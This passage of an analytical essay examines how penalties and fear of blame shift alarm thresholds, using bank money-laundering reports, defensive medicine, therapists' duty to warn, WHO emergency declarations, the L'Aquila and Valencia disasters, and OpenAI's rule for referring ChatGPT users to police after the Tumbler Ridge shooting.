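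This estimate depends heavily on the 4% false-positive rate, which comes from a single medical study. If the rate were 3%, the best threshold would be 5.0% and 67% of doctors would be scanning too readily. If scans never gave false positives, the best threshold would be 1.5% and only 10% of doctors would be scanning too readily, so most would look too reluctant. Halving the value of a life to $500,000 raises the best threshold to 14.3%. An independent estimate of R_S is essential, but its errors can be large enough to reverse the direction of the gap.

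With this method, it is also hard to tell a low threshold from a mistaken belief. A doctor who overestimates the risk to every patient will order the same scans as one who is more afraid of missing a clot. Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors made many errors in judging particular patients, giving too little weight to a recent hospital stay or a previous clot and too much to lung and heart conditions with similar symptoms. These errors cost patients and insurers more than four times as much as the excess scanning did.

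Doctors' low thresholds don't necessarily come from self-protection. Emergency doctors earn nothing extra from Medicare for ordering a scan, and Abaluck and colleagues found no evidence that limits on malpractice suits were related to doctors' thresholds. If scans and treatment cost no money, the best threshold would be 4.3%, very close to the median doctor's. Many doctors may be doing what is best for each patient without considering the cost to Medicare.

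## What changes when penalties change: bank reports, malpractice and the duty to warn

Changes in the law can show whether fear of blame moves a threshold, because a legislature or regulator can raise the penalty on the person responsible for a miss while the danger to the public stays about the same. If people then raise more alarms, the harsher penalty is a likely reason.

More alarms do not necessarily mean a lower threshold. People who face heavier penalties may also look harder for trouble and so detect it better, or avoid work that could get them blamed. If only the threshold falls, the extra alarms should come from cases too weak to meet the old one, so a smaller share of all alarms will be justified. If detection also improves, that share may hold steady or rise.

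### What one-sided fines do to bank reports

Banks have to report transactions that may be money laundering. In the United States, they send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that passes them to investigators. An older rule requires a report of every cash transaction above $10,000, but launderers can split a deposit into smaller ones. When regulators introduced the suspicious activity report in 1996, they deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not work around it. Regulators fine banks that fail to report laundering, but not banks that report innocent customers (who have included the former presidential candidate Bob Dole), so f in the visibility formula is close to zero.

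*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models the effect of such fines. A bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of laundering, and then decides whether to report. The report can't convey how strong the evidence was, so the state sees only whether the bank filed one. The state then chooses the probability that it will investigate. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

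Suppose that 1% of 100,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 10,800 transactions, of which 900 (8.3%) are laundering, and low for 89,200, of which 100 (0.11%) are. Suppose also that a successful prosecution is worth $50,000 to society and that investigating a transaction with probability I costs $5,000 × I². The state's best policy is then to set I to five times the probability that the transaction is laundering.

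If the bank reports only high signals, the state investigates 42% of the reported transactions and 0.56% of the others. These roughly 5,000 investigations uncover about 376 of the 1,000 laundering cases. If the bank reports everything, the state learns nothing from the reports and investigates 5% of all transactions. That is still 5,000 investigations, but they uncover only 50 cases, as many as if the bank had reported nothing.

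A bank that has examined a transaction reports it when the probability of laundering, times the chance that the state would discover it, times the fine, exceeds the cost of filing. Its alarm threshold is therefore

(cost of filing)/(chance of discovery × fine),

which is the weather forecasters' rule C/L with the expected fine as the loss. Doubling the fine halves the threshold. If a report costs $50 and an examination costs $1, a fine of less than about $127,000 is too small to make examining transactions worthwhile. Above about $8 million, the bank does best to report even the low signals. Between these figures it reports only the high ones, which is what the public needs.

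As fines rise, prosecutions therefore first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the information Laffer curve, after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue. Society is worse off with very high fines than with none, because the state catches the same number of launderers while banks pay to examine and report every transaction.

The model also implies that the best fine falls as laundering becomes more harmful. If a prosecution is worth $100,000 instead of $50,000, the state investigates twice as often, which doubles the bank's chance of getting caught. The range of fines that work falls to between about $63,000 and $4 million. A $5 million fine that worked before now makes the bank report everything. This result depends on the state having more investigators to send. If their number were fixed, the chance of discovery would not rise, and there would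 be no reason to cut the fine.

Sometimes no fine alone will make a bank examine transactions and report only the high signals. Suppose software cuts the cost of filing to 10 cents, while an examination still costs $1. The bank will examine transactions only if the fine is at least $20,000, but any fine above $16,000 will make it report the low signals too. If the state charges $5 for each report, any fine between about $31,000 and $812,000 will make the bank report only the high signals. The fee makes false alarms costly to the bank. Takáts also regards it as a charge for the harm each report does by making the others less informative, and suggests that the state could return the money to the banking industry as a whole.

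### Fines, filings and prosecutions in the United States

Takáts compared the model with American records. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Estimates of money laundering stayed at around 8% of GDP, so a fall in laundering is unlikely to explain the drop in prosecutions.

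FinCEN thought banks were reporting defensively. It warned in 2005 that institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The trends fit the model, but they are national and have no control group. Prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN's first fine, and Takáts's series ends in 2003, too early to show the effect of the largest fines. Takáts can point to earlier penalties, since fines and restitution of all kinds rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. But the attacks of September 2001 changed investigators' priorities and the banks' legal duties at about the same time. The series also counts only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so it leaves out cases in which a report helped convict someone of a worse crime. The filings are good evidence that banks respond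 to penalties, but the fall in prosecutions is weak evidence that the response did harm.

### Italian inspections and Dutch cooperation

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of Italy study, has the control group that Takáts lacked. It followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to discipline, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. The researchers compared each inspected bank, before and after the inspection, with uninspected banks of similar size, location and reporting history.

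Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports than they otherwise would have. Only inspections that led to discipline had a clear effect, which suggests the banks responded to the penalty and not just the visit. Larger banks responded more strongly.

Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk in each one from 0 to 5. After an inspection, a bank filed about 1.7 more high-rated reports and 1.6 more low-rated ones per quarter. The share with high ratings did not change significantly, though the estimate is imprecise enough that the share could have fallen by about two percentage points. The banks' own ratings shifted towards high risk, as they marked 17% more reports as high-risk and only 7% more as low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting laundering, or may have wanted to look as if they had.

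If the inspected banks had only lowered their threshold, they should have added mostly weak reports, so they probably also examined transactions more closely. Gara and colleagues present their result as evidence against the crying-wolf effect, but it also fits Takáts's model, in which moderate penalties make banks examine transactions they would otherwise ignore. The typical inspected bank had been filing about two reports a quarter, far from reporting everything. The study is also limited because supervisors did not choose banks at random and a high rating from the intelligence unit is not a conviction.

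The effect of a penalty may also depend on how regulators and businesses deal with each other. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the United States with the Netherlands. Both countries replaced precise rules about which transactions to report with an instruction to report whatever seemed suspicious, partly because precise rules encourage useless reports of anything that meets the criteria. In the United States the number of reports rose and their quality fell, while in the Netherlands the number fell and quality seems to have improved, judging by the relative number of convictions.

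Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to legal culture. American regulators and courts rely on heavy sanctions and litigation, while Dutch regulators prefer informal cooperation. A bank that expects a conversation after an honest mistake has less reason to report defensively than one that expects a lawsuit. Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could easily lower its sanctions, because its legal system depends on them for deterrence. The comparison covers only two countries, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

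*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found more signs of defensive reporting after Italy made the same change in 2009. Reports grew faster than banking activity until 2012. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009, 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011. The researchers credit a new computer system for the later improvement, but the unit also had a backlog, and in 2011 it analysed 37% fewer reports than it received from financial firms.

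The researchers conclude that banks were demanding less evidence before they reported a customer. They measure that evidence with an index based on the number of reports relative to recorded crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, so the index falls whenever reports rise faster than recorded crime, for whatever reason. The dismissals are better evidence of a lower threshold, because they suggest that the extra reports were weaker. The researchers also infer that banks missed fewer cases, but only from their theoretical model, since nobody could count the missed cases.

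### Nearly five million reports a year

American institutions now file about seven times as many reports as in 2004, when they filed fewer than 700,000. Part of the growth came from new duties on businesses such as casinos and money transmitters. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total at 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025. In 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on TD Bank, the security company Brink's and a casino, about 37 times its fines for reporting failures in 2004.

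About one in ten criminal investigations that the US tax service opened in 2025 began with a suspicious activity report. The FBI counted about 20,000 such reports on the subjects of its investigations in five major programmes, or 0.4% of the year's filings. The rest were not all false alarms, since other agencies search the same database and a report may become useful years later. In a survey of people who search the database, 91% called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but they were rating it as a whole, so the survey doesn't show whether the last million reports added anything.

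The Treasury has begun to reduce the pressure to file. FinCEN (2025) issued guidance in October 2025 intended to let institutions concentrate on the activity most useful to investigators. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, the guidance confirms that no rule explicitly requires a bank to document a decision not to report. Deciding not to report therefore takes less work, but banks may also keep fewer records of the cases they considered and did not report, which researchers would need to measure the banks' thresholds.

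In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform. Once a bank had a proper anti-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running the programme. Banks would have less to fear from an occasional miss, much as Takáts recommended, but would still pay no fee for a needless report. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. If the rule takes effect, filings should fall, and the quality of the remaining reports would show whether banks had mainly raised their reporting thresholds or were checking less carefully.

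### Patients who could not sue

Doctors who fear a lawsuit may order tests and treatment mainly to protect themselves, the medical equivalent of defensive reporting. To measure this defensive medicine, researchers need to know what the same doctors would do if nobody could sue them. The American military came close to providing this comparison. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1950, active-duty service members had been unable to sue over negligent care in military hospitals, though their spouses and children could. Anyone treated in a civilian hospital could sue.

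In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate how liability affects spending. They compared how spending changed for service members and for their families when the military closed a base hospital and its patients had to go elsewhere. Both groups moved to civilian care, but only the service members moved from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could. If spending rose by 3% for families and 8% for service members, for example, the extra 5 percentage points would be the estimated effect of liability. Simply comparing the two groups' spending would be misleading because they differ in age and health. Comparing military with civilian hospitals would also be misleading because they differ in much more than liability.

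They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This implies that liability pushes doctors slightly towards too much care, which corresponds to a threshold gap below 1. But a missed diagnosis that harms one patient in several thousand might not show up in the outcomes they measured.

The 5% may understate the effect of blame. Military doctors who treated both groups may have carried habits from patients who could sue to patients who could not. As in the veterans' hospitals, immunity also protected doctors only from lawsuits, and their colleagues could still judge them. The result is compatible with the study of scans for lung clots, which found no link between limits on malpractice suits and doctors' thresholds. Patients can still sue under such limits, and a change of about 5% would be easy to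 miss when doctors' habits vary so widely.

Spending measures a threshold only indirectly, since it combines the number of tests with their price and the length of the stay. Still, a change in skill is an unlikely explanation, because the estimate compares a group that gained a legal right with one that already had it.

### Therapists with a duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients seriously threaten. Other states later adopted their own rules, some requiring therapists to warn potential victims and others only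 permitting it.

Before these rules, therapists risked a complaint if they broke a patient's confidence but had little to fear from the law if they kept quiet. A mandatory duty penalizes silence and so raises R_P. If therapists then give more warnings and nothing else changes, some people who would have died should survive.

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found the opposite. Edwards compared homicide rates within each state before and after its rule took effect, using differences in when and how states acted. Laws that made warnings mandatory increased homicides by about 5%.

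The likely explanation is that patients and therapists changed their behaviour. Patients who know that therapists must report threats may keep violent thoughts to themselves or avoid treatment. Therapists may refuse patients who seem dangerous, because they can't be held liable for a patient they never see.

Suppose that 100 people are close to committing a murder, that all of them talk openly to a therapist, and that treatment alone stops 60. A duty to warn saves half of the remaining 40 victims, so murders fall from 40 to 20. But if the duty makes a share s of the 100 stop talking, their treatment fails and their victims get no warning. There are then 100s + 20(1 − s) murders, or 20 + 80s. The law increases murders once s exceeds 25%, even if therapists warn at the right threshold whenever a patient confides in them.

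Edwards's estimate is large enough to call for caution. If people who were in treatment, or would have been, committed one homicide in twenty before the laws, their rate would have had to double to raise the total by 5%. States also did not adopt the laws at random, and a state that acted after a rise in violence might have seen more violence anyway. Some of the comparison states may already have had a similar law, which can distort the estimate if the effect grows over time. Edwards did not count warnings, so the study can't show whether therapists lowered their thresholds.

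### A lower threshold or a worse result

The clearest signs that penalties move a threshold come from military hospitals, where care changed with patients' right to sue, and from Italy, where dismissed reports rose after 2009. The Italian inspections show that banks respond to discipline, but the quality of their reports held steady, which suggests greater effort as much as a lower threshold. American banks filed more reports as fines rose, and FinCEN's complaints about defensive reporting make a lower threshold plausible there too.

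There is less evidence that the public suffered. Edwards provides the only direct estimate of serious harm, and that harm may have come from patients staying silent rather than from too many warnings. Frakes and Gruber found extra spending without a measurable benefit, which is a modest loss. The fall in prosecutions that Takáts reports would be a larger loss if fines had caused it, but the national trends can't establish that.

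## What inquiries found about emergency warnings: WHO, L'Aquila and Valencia

Statistics on fines and lawsuits can show that a profession responds to penalties, but not why one official stayed silent on a particular day. Inquiries and courts can get closer to an answer because investigators read emails, listen to recordings and question the people involved. They have examined the World Health Organization's declarations over influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the meeting of experts in L'Aquila, Italy, just before an earthquake, and the late flood alert in Valencia in 2024.

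### The influenza alarm of 2009

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, let the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. A declaration is meant to bring in money and staff, but it can also frighten governments into restricting travel and trade. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, made the first declaration on 25 April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. WHO also had a separate scale of pandemic phases. According to a chronology by IP-Watch (2010), WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 5 within four days, but the expert committee was not ready to go further on 5 June. Chan declared phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June.

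The early figures were alarming. Of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range was about five times later estimates of the death toll. The great majority of people who caught the virus did not need hospital care.

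The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, then complained in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) that WHO had vastly overestimated the danger, and that official advice had caused unjustified fear and wasted large sums of public money. It was also worried about the influence of drug companies, some of which had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6.

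WHO asked a committee of outside experts to investigate and gave them its internal documents. In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), they reported no evidence of malfeasance or commercial influence. They found that WHO had delayed phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, and they objected that critics were judging the decision with hindsight. Member states still gave Chan a second term in 2012.

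Whether WHO's pandemic declaration was a false alarm depends on the definition of a pandemic. WHO's official definition required only that the virus spread widely, which it did. But a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and by that standard the alarm was false. WHO then changed some of its pages without explanation, kept the names of its expert committee's members secret and stopped its routine press conferences. The reviewers thought this had fed the suspicion, so some of the blame was for how WHO behaved after raising the alarm.

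The reviewers attributed the declaration to the ethos of public health, which holds that it is better to err on the side of safety. That is a low alarm threshold, and the review contains no evidence that officials adopted it to protect themselves. But if a severe pandemic had followed months of silence, the damage to WHO would have been far worse than a parliamentary resolution. An official who feared only blame would probably have made the same declaration, so we can't infer the motive from the decision.

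### The Ebola delay of 2014

Five years later WHO made the opposite error. It announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* describes internal WHO messages from the following months, obtained by the Associated Press. A memo of 25 March reported that health workers were dying and that there might be cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In mid-April, after at least 100 deaths, an Ebola specialist in the Africa office wrote to Geneva that "what we see is the tip of an iceberg". Earlier that month, a WHO spokesman had told reporters that the outbreak was no different from previous ones.

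On 4 June, a scientist told Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied that this would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June, Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others advised Chan that a declaration, or even an expert committee meeting to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

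Most of the reasons for waiting given in the messages are not personal costs. Economic harm to poor countries, for example, is a cost to society of raising the alarm, even when the alarm is justified. The fear of such harm was realistic, since more than 40 countries later imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice. In the forecasters' rule C/(eL), this harm belongs in C, the cost of acting.

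Briand doubted that a declaration would help, which implies a low estimate of e, the share of the loss that a declaration would prevent. Suppose a declaration costs 1 unit in lost trade and travel, and an uncontrolled epidemic costs 50. If the declaration would prevent 4% of that loss, the threshold is 1/(0.04 × 50), or 50%. If it would prevent 40%, the threshold is 5%. Two officials who care only about the public could disagree about whether to act at any probability between 5% and 50%. After the declaration, the United States sent up to 3,000 troops and other governments promised clinics and staff, which suggests that Briand's estimate of e was too low. But Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, has argued that the declaration mainly led people to restrict travel.

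The fear of offending governments is harder to classify. Guinea's health ministry was already withholding figures on suspected cases, and if angered it might have shared even less, which would have harmed the public. But angering the ministry could also hurt an official's career. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO official who later sat on its Ebola committee, told the Associated Press that WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. His remark is the most direct testimony of a personal incentive to stay silent, though it was about WHO in general, not the advice in June.

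The earlier criticism over influenza may also have contributed to the delay. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), made up of outside experts appointed at the request of WHO's governing board, included it among the reasons, alongside concerns about challenging governments and about trade. But it is one clause in a long list that also covers unreliable data, weak surveillance and the hiding of cases, so its weight is impossible to judge. Chan had also declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, a month before the memo, which is evidence against this explanation. If the 2009 criticism had made her reluctant to declare emergencies, she would presumably have hesitated then too, although the effect of polio on WHO's own eradication programme gave WHO a strong reason to act.

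Experts had also underestimated the disease. The two dozen known Ebola outbreaks before 2014 had caused a total of about 2,200 infections, and an American specialist came home from Guinea in May believing that this one would soon end. Liberia reported no new cases between 9 April and the end of May. Officials who thought an epidemic very unlikely would have kept quiet whatever they stood to lose. This explains their silence in May better than their silence in June, when the memo itself warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau.

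A WHO spokeswoman told reporters that political considerations "did not play a role" and that people had misread the leaked documents, according to CTV News. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel neither ruled out political influence nor confirmed it. It found that "independent and courageous decision-making" had been absent in the early months, but it blamed no individual. Chan remained Director-General until her term ended in 2017. WHO itself suffered more, since the United Nations created a separate mission to run the response.

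The panel's proposals would have changed the costs of an alarm without punishing anyone. WHO could only declare a full emergency or declare nothing, so the panel suggested an intermediate alert. If this alert cost a tenth as much as a full declaration and achieved half the benefit, C/(eL) would fall by a factor of five, and an official with a 25% threshold for a full emergency could issue the intermediate alert at 5%. The panel also suggested insurance to pay countries for the economic damage of reporting an outbreak. *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) proposed ten further reforms, and CIDRAP's *Ebola review calls for reforms to boost global outbreak response* lists protection from political pressure among their aims. The official review, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), was more conservative, concluding that the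 treaty's text was sound and that governments had failed to carry it out.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila for months when a magnitude 4 tremor struck on 30 March 2009. The next day Italy's Major Risks Commission, which advises the national civil protection department, met in the city. On 6 April a much larger earthquake killed more than 300 people.

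The experts knew that a swarm of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, but that most swarms end without one. According to the minutes, one seismologist said a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out. But shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large one less likely in this way.

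In October 2012 a court found seven people who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* explains that the trial examined only how the defendants behaved at the meeting and what they told the public immediately afterwards, although many reports described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. The court reasoned that some residents, who usually slept outdoors after a strong tremor, had stayed inside because of the reassurance. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed that outcome a year later.

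Reassurance can be a worse error than silence because it may discourage precautions that people would otherwise take. Suppose that after a strong tremor 30% of residents would sleep outdoors if officials said nothing, 80% if officials advised it, and only 10% if officials said there was no danger. If everyone who stays inside faces the same risk, an earthquake would kill 70% as many people after silence as it would if everyone stayed inside, compared with 20% after a warning and 90% after reassurance. An official may therefore have good reason to say nothing when the probability of an earthquake is too low for a warning but too high for an all-clear.

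The best evidence of motive comes from a telephone call that police recorded. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, described the coming meeting as a media operation to calm residents and silence people who were spreading alarm. A local technician had been predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements, and the authorities had reported the technician to prosecutors for causing panic. The recording shows that the department had decided what the public should hear before the experts met. Fear of public panic would explain the call as well as fear of blame would, and a court later acquitted Bertolaso. The call also suggests that the experts were not choosing a single alarm threshold, since officials had not asked them whether the probability of an earthquake was high enough to justify a warning.

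In a 2018 behavioural analysis of the L'Aquila trial, Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori argue that politicians should decide how much risk a community will accept, but often don't. When they don't, the scientist or civil protection officer in effect sets the threshold and takes the blame for it. Two of the three worked for the department at the centre of the case, and Dolce had been one of the seven defendants, so they know the case well but are not impartial.

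### Italian warnings after the convictions

The convictions abruptly changed the personal consequences officials faced. AP's *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012) reports that four senior disaster officials, including the commission's president, resigned the day after the verdict, arguing that they could no longer do their jobs effectively. Three months later, during a swarm of tremors in Garfagnana, Tuscany, local councils advised thousands of people to sleep in their cars or in schools, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. No large earthquake followed. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) quotes the new head of civil protection, Franco Gabrielli, calling the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence".

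Gabrielli's spokeswoman told the BBC that if scientists put a risk somewhere between zero and 40%, they would now report 40% even if they thought it closer to zero. This changes the probability that reaches the decision-maker rather than the decision-maker's threshold. If scientists think the chance is 5% but report 40%, the reported odds are 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 19, nearly 13 times higher. A mayor who acts at exactly the right threshold will then order evacuations as readily as one who is told 5% and has a threshold gap of about 0.08, but an audit of only the mayor's reasoning would not detect the error.

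National television had warned of possible strong tremors in the same valley, Garfagnana, on 23 January 1985. People left their homes, and nothing happened. Critics then accused the civil protection service of causing a false alarm, which is an offence in Italy. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) compared the two nights and suggested that officials now preferred this accusation to a conviction for failing to warn. If so, R_P had risen, and officials issued alarms more readily.

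The timing and the spokeswoman's account both support that reading, but Garfagnana is only one case. Stefano Gresta, president of the national geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had affected scientists but thought poor communication between the authorities had also contributed. The panic began with one council's tweet advising people to sleep away from home. The valley had also suffered a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in 1920, so its mayors had reason to be careful.

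*The legal status of Uncertainty* (Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues, 2011) describes how Italian civil protection staff were frightened even before 2012 by a trial over a missed flood at Vibo Valentia in 2006. In 2013 a court sentenced the mayor of Sarno to five years in prison for not ordering an evacuation before a landslide in 1998. Any increase in Italian warnings after L'Aquila may therefore reflect a series of prosecutions rather than that case alone.

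The concern has continued since the acquittals. CIMA Research Foundation's *Natural disasters and criminal liability* (2026) introduces a book whose contributors argue that the threat of prosecution encourages civil protection staff to favour extremely cautious forecasts, which weakens warnings and public trust. Fear could plausibly have this effect because Italian flood warnings combine a computer model with technicians' own judgement, so two technicians can issue different alerts from the same model output (CIMA Research Foundation, *Effectiveness of the Italian Warning System*).

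Banks filed more reports after higher fines, and Italian officials may likewise have issued more warnings after prison sentences. A fair test would be to count the warnings in each region, and the floods that followed them, before and after each prosecution. If fear of the L'Aquila verdict raised the number of needless warnings, that number should have fallen somewhat after the 2014 acquittals. If it stayed high, other prosecutions or a permanent change in professional habits would be a more likely cause.

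### The late alert in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain flooded towns around Valencia, on Spain's east coast, and killed about 230 people in the province. The national weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, before 8 a.m. that day. The University of Valencia had cancelled the day's classes the previous evening. But the regional government, which is responsible for emergencies, did not convene its coordinating committee until 5 p.m., and it did not send an alert to mobile phones until 8.11 p.m., after the water had swept through several towns.

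The university and the government had access to the same weather forecasts, but cancelling classes means losing a day's teaching, while telling a whole province to stay at home on a working Tuesday closes shops and factories. Their different decisions are therefore not in themselves evidence of a threshold gap. By the afternoon, however, the government could have sent a less disruptive message telling people to keep away from ravines and underground car parks.

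Some explanations for the delay do not involve thresholds. The regional government blamed the river authority, a national body, for failing to report the rising water in the Poyo ravine for more than two hours, until 6.43 p.m. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, said in a television interview that she had learned of the phone alert system only that evening. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant with a journalist and reached the committee after the alert had gone out. If these accounts are right, the officials lacked information, training and leadership, and a lower threshold would have helped only if someone had been ready to act on it.

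Witnesses have described a debate in the committee about whether the region had the legal power to order people to stay indoors, which suggests that officials feared acting wrongly. Officials who worry about exceeding their powers risk personal blame if they act but not if they wait, at least until people die. But their legal doubts may also have reflected a sincere concern for the law, and advice to stay at home would not have needed the same powers as an order.

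The failure to warn in time had personal consequences for the officials. Mazón dismissed Pradas in November 2024, and a judge in the town of Catarroja later placed Pradas and former deputy Emilio Argüeso under investigation for negligent homicide. The judge wrote that the alert had been late and wrong in its content. Mazón resisted calls for his resignation for a year, then announced it on 3 November 2025, days after victims' relatives heckled him at a memorial service. The criminal inquiry was still open at the end of 2025.

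In late September 2025, when the remains of a hurricane brought another red warning, the regional government sent phone alerts early and closed schools. Officials may have acted early because the penalty for failing to warn had become more vivid to them, or because they had learned to use the alert system. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing when the government sent alerts in storms of similar strength before and after the disaster, including storms for which it sent none.

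### The cases nobody investigates

Records like these are useful for establishing the order of events. Without the emails, it would be hard to show that WHO staff had proposed an Ebola declaration two months before Chan made one. Records can also reveal motives, but people seldom write down that they are protecting themselves. The clearest statements about self-protection came from Gabrielli's spokeswoman and from Tomori, both describing other people.

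Readers can also infer a limit on an official's threshold from a file if it contains a probability. If Briand and Fukuda had written in June that there was a 30% chance of a regional epidemic, their advice to wait would have implied that they considered a miss less than 2.3 times as bad as a needless declaration. They gave no figure, so readers have to guess whether they thought the epidemic unlikely or the declaration harmful.

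The record of a single case cannot show how often officials were right not to raise an alarm. WHO monitors about 800 outbreaks a year, so it monitored more than 4,000 between the influenza declaration of April 2009 and the Ebola declaration of August 2014. It declared three emergencies in that time. Its silence about nearly all the other outbreaks prompted no inquiry because little came of them.

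Suppose that 40 of those outbreaks had produced emails as worried as the ones about Ebola, and that two became disasters. A reviewer who read only the files on those two would find that staff had given clear warnings in both, and might conclude that managers should always act on such emails. But only 5% of the 40 warnings came true. Acting on them all would be right only if a miss were more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the two files don't show whether it is.

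Hindsight bias makes this worse. The choice of cases also affects the reforms that follow. Inquiries into misses usually recommend more alarms, while a parliament that investigates a needless alarm will want fewer. Disasters attract more investigators than needless alarms do, so the recommendations will tend to push thresholds down. The response to the Joplin tornado was an exception.

Reviewers could correct for this by examining decisions that ended quietly. A simple random sample of 200 of WHO's 4,000 outbreaks would probably contain none of the three emergencies and few close calls. Reviewers would do better to open every file in which staff had proposed an alarm, plus a random sample of the others, and weight the sampled files to account for the unopened ones. If the files also contained the kind of audit trail proposed for volcano decisions, reviewers could estimate the officials' threshold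 as well.

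## AI companies deciding whether to alert the authorities

Companies that run AI chatbots often hold evidence of danger that no public official has. Users type plans, fantasies and confessions into the chatbot, software scans the conversations for warning signs, and a small team decides whether to tell anyone outside the company. Like a duty volcanologist or a bank's compliance office, the team can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Outsiders can see part of the threshold at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company has published its rule for contacting the police, loosened it, and explained how it applied the older version to a user who later carried out a mass shooting.

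### The account that OpenAI closed in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed six people at the secondary school and injured 27 others before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to staff, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They closed the account but did not refer the case, because they had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted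 about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) heard from the company only after the shooting.

"Credible" concerns the probability of an attack and "imminent" concerns its timing. The attack came eight months after the review, so the reviewers may have been right that it was not imminent. Waiting for imminence makes sense for a volcanologist, who will see more evidence as an eruption approaches. But OpenAI cut itself off from further evidence by closing the account, so June was probably its best chance to raise the alarm. O'Leary disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, although the company has a system for catching banned users who return.

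OpenAI had begun changing its rule before the shooting, so anger over Tumbler Ridge can't be the only cause of the change. In the letter, which came 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria. The revised criteria allow a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had already faced criticism over earlier deaths. Gizmodo described the company's rule of reporting imminent threats to the police amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut that reports had linked to ChatGPT.

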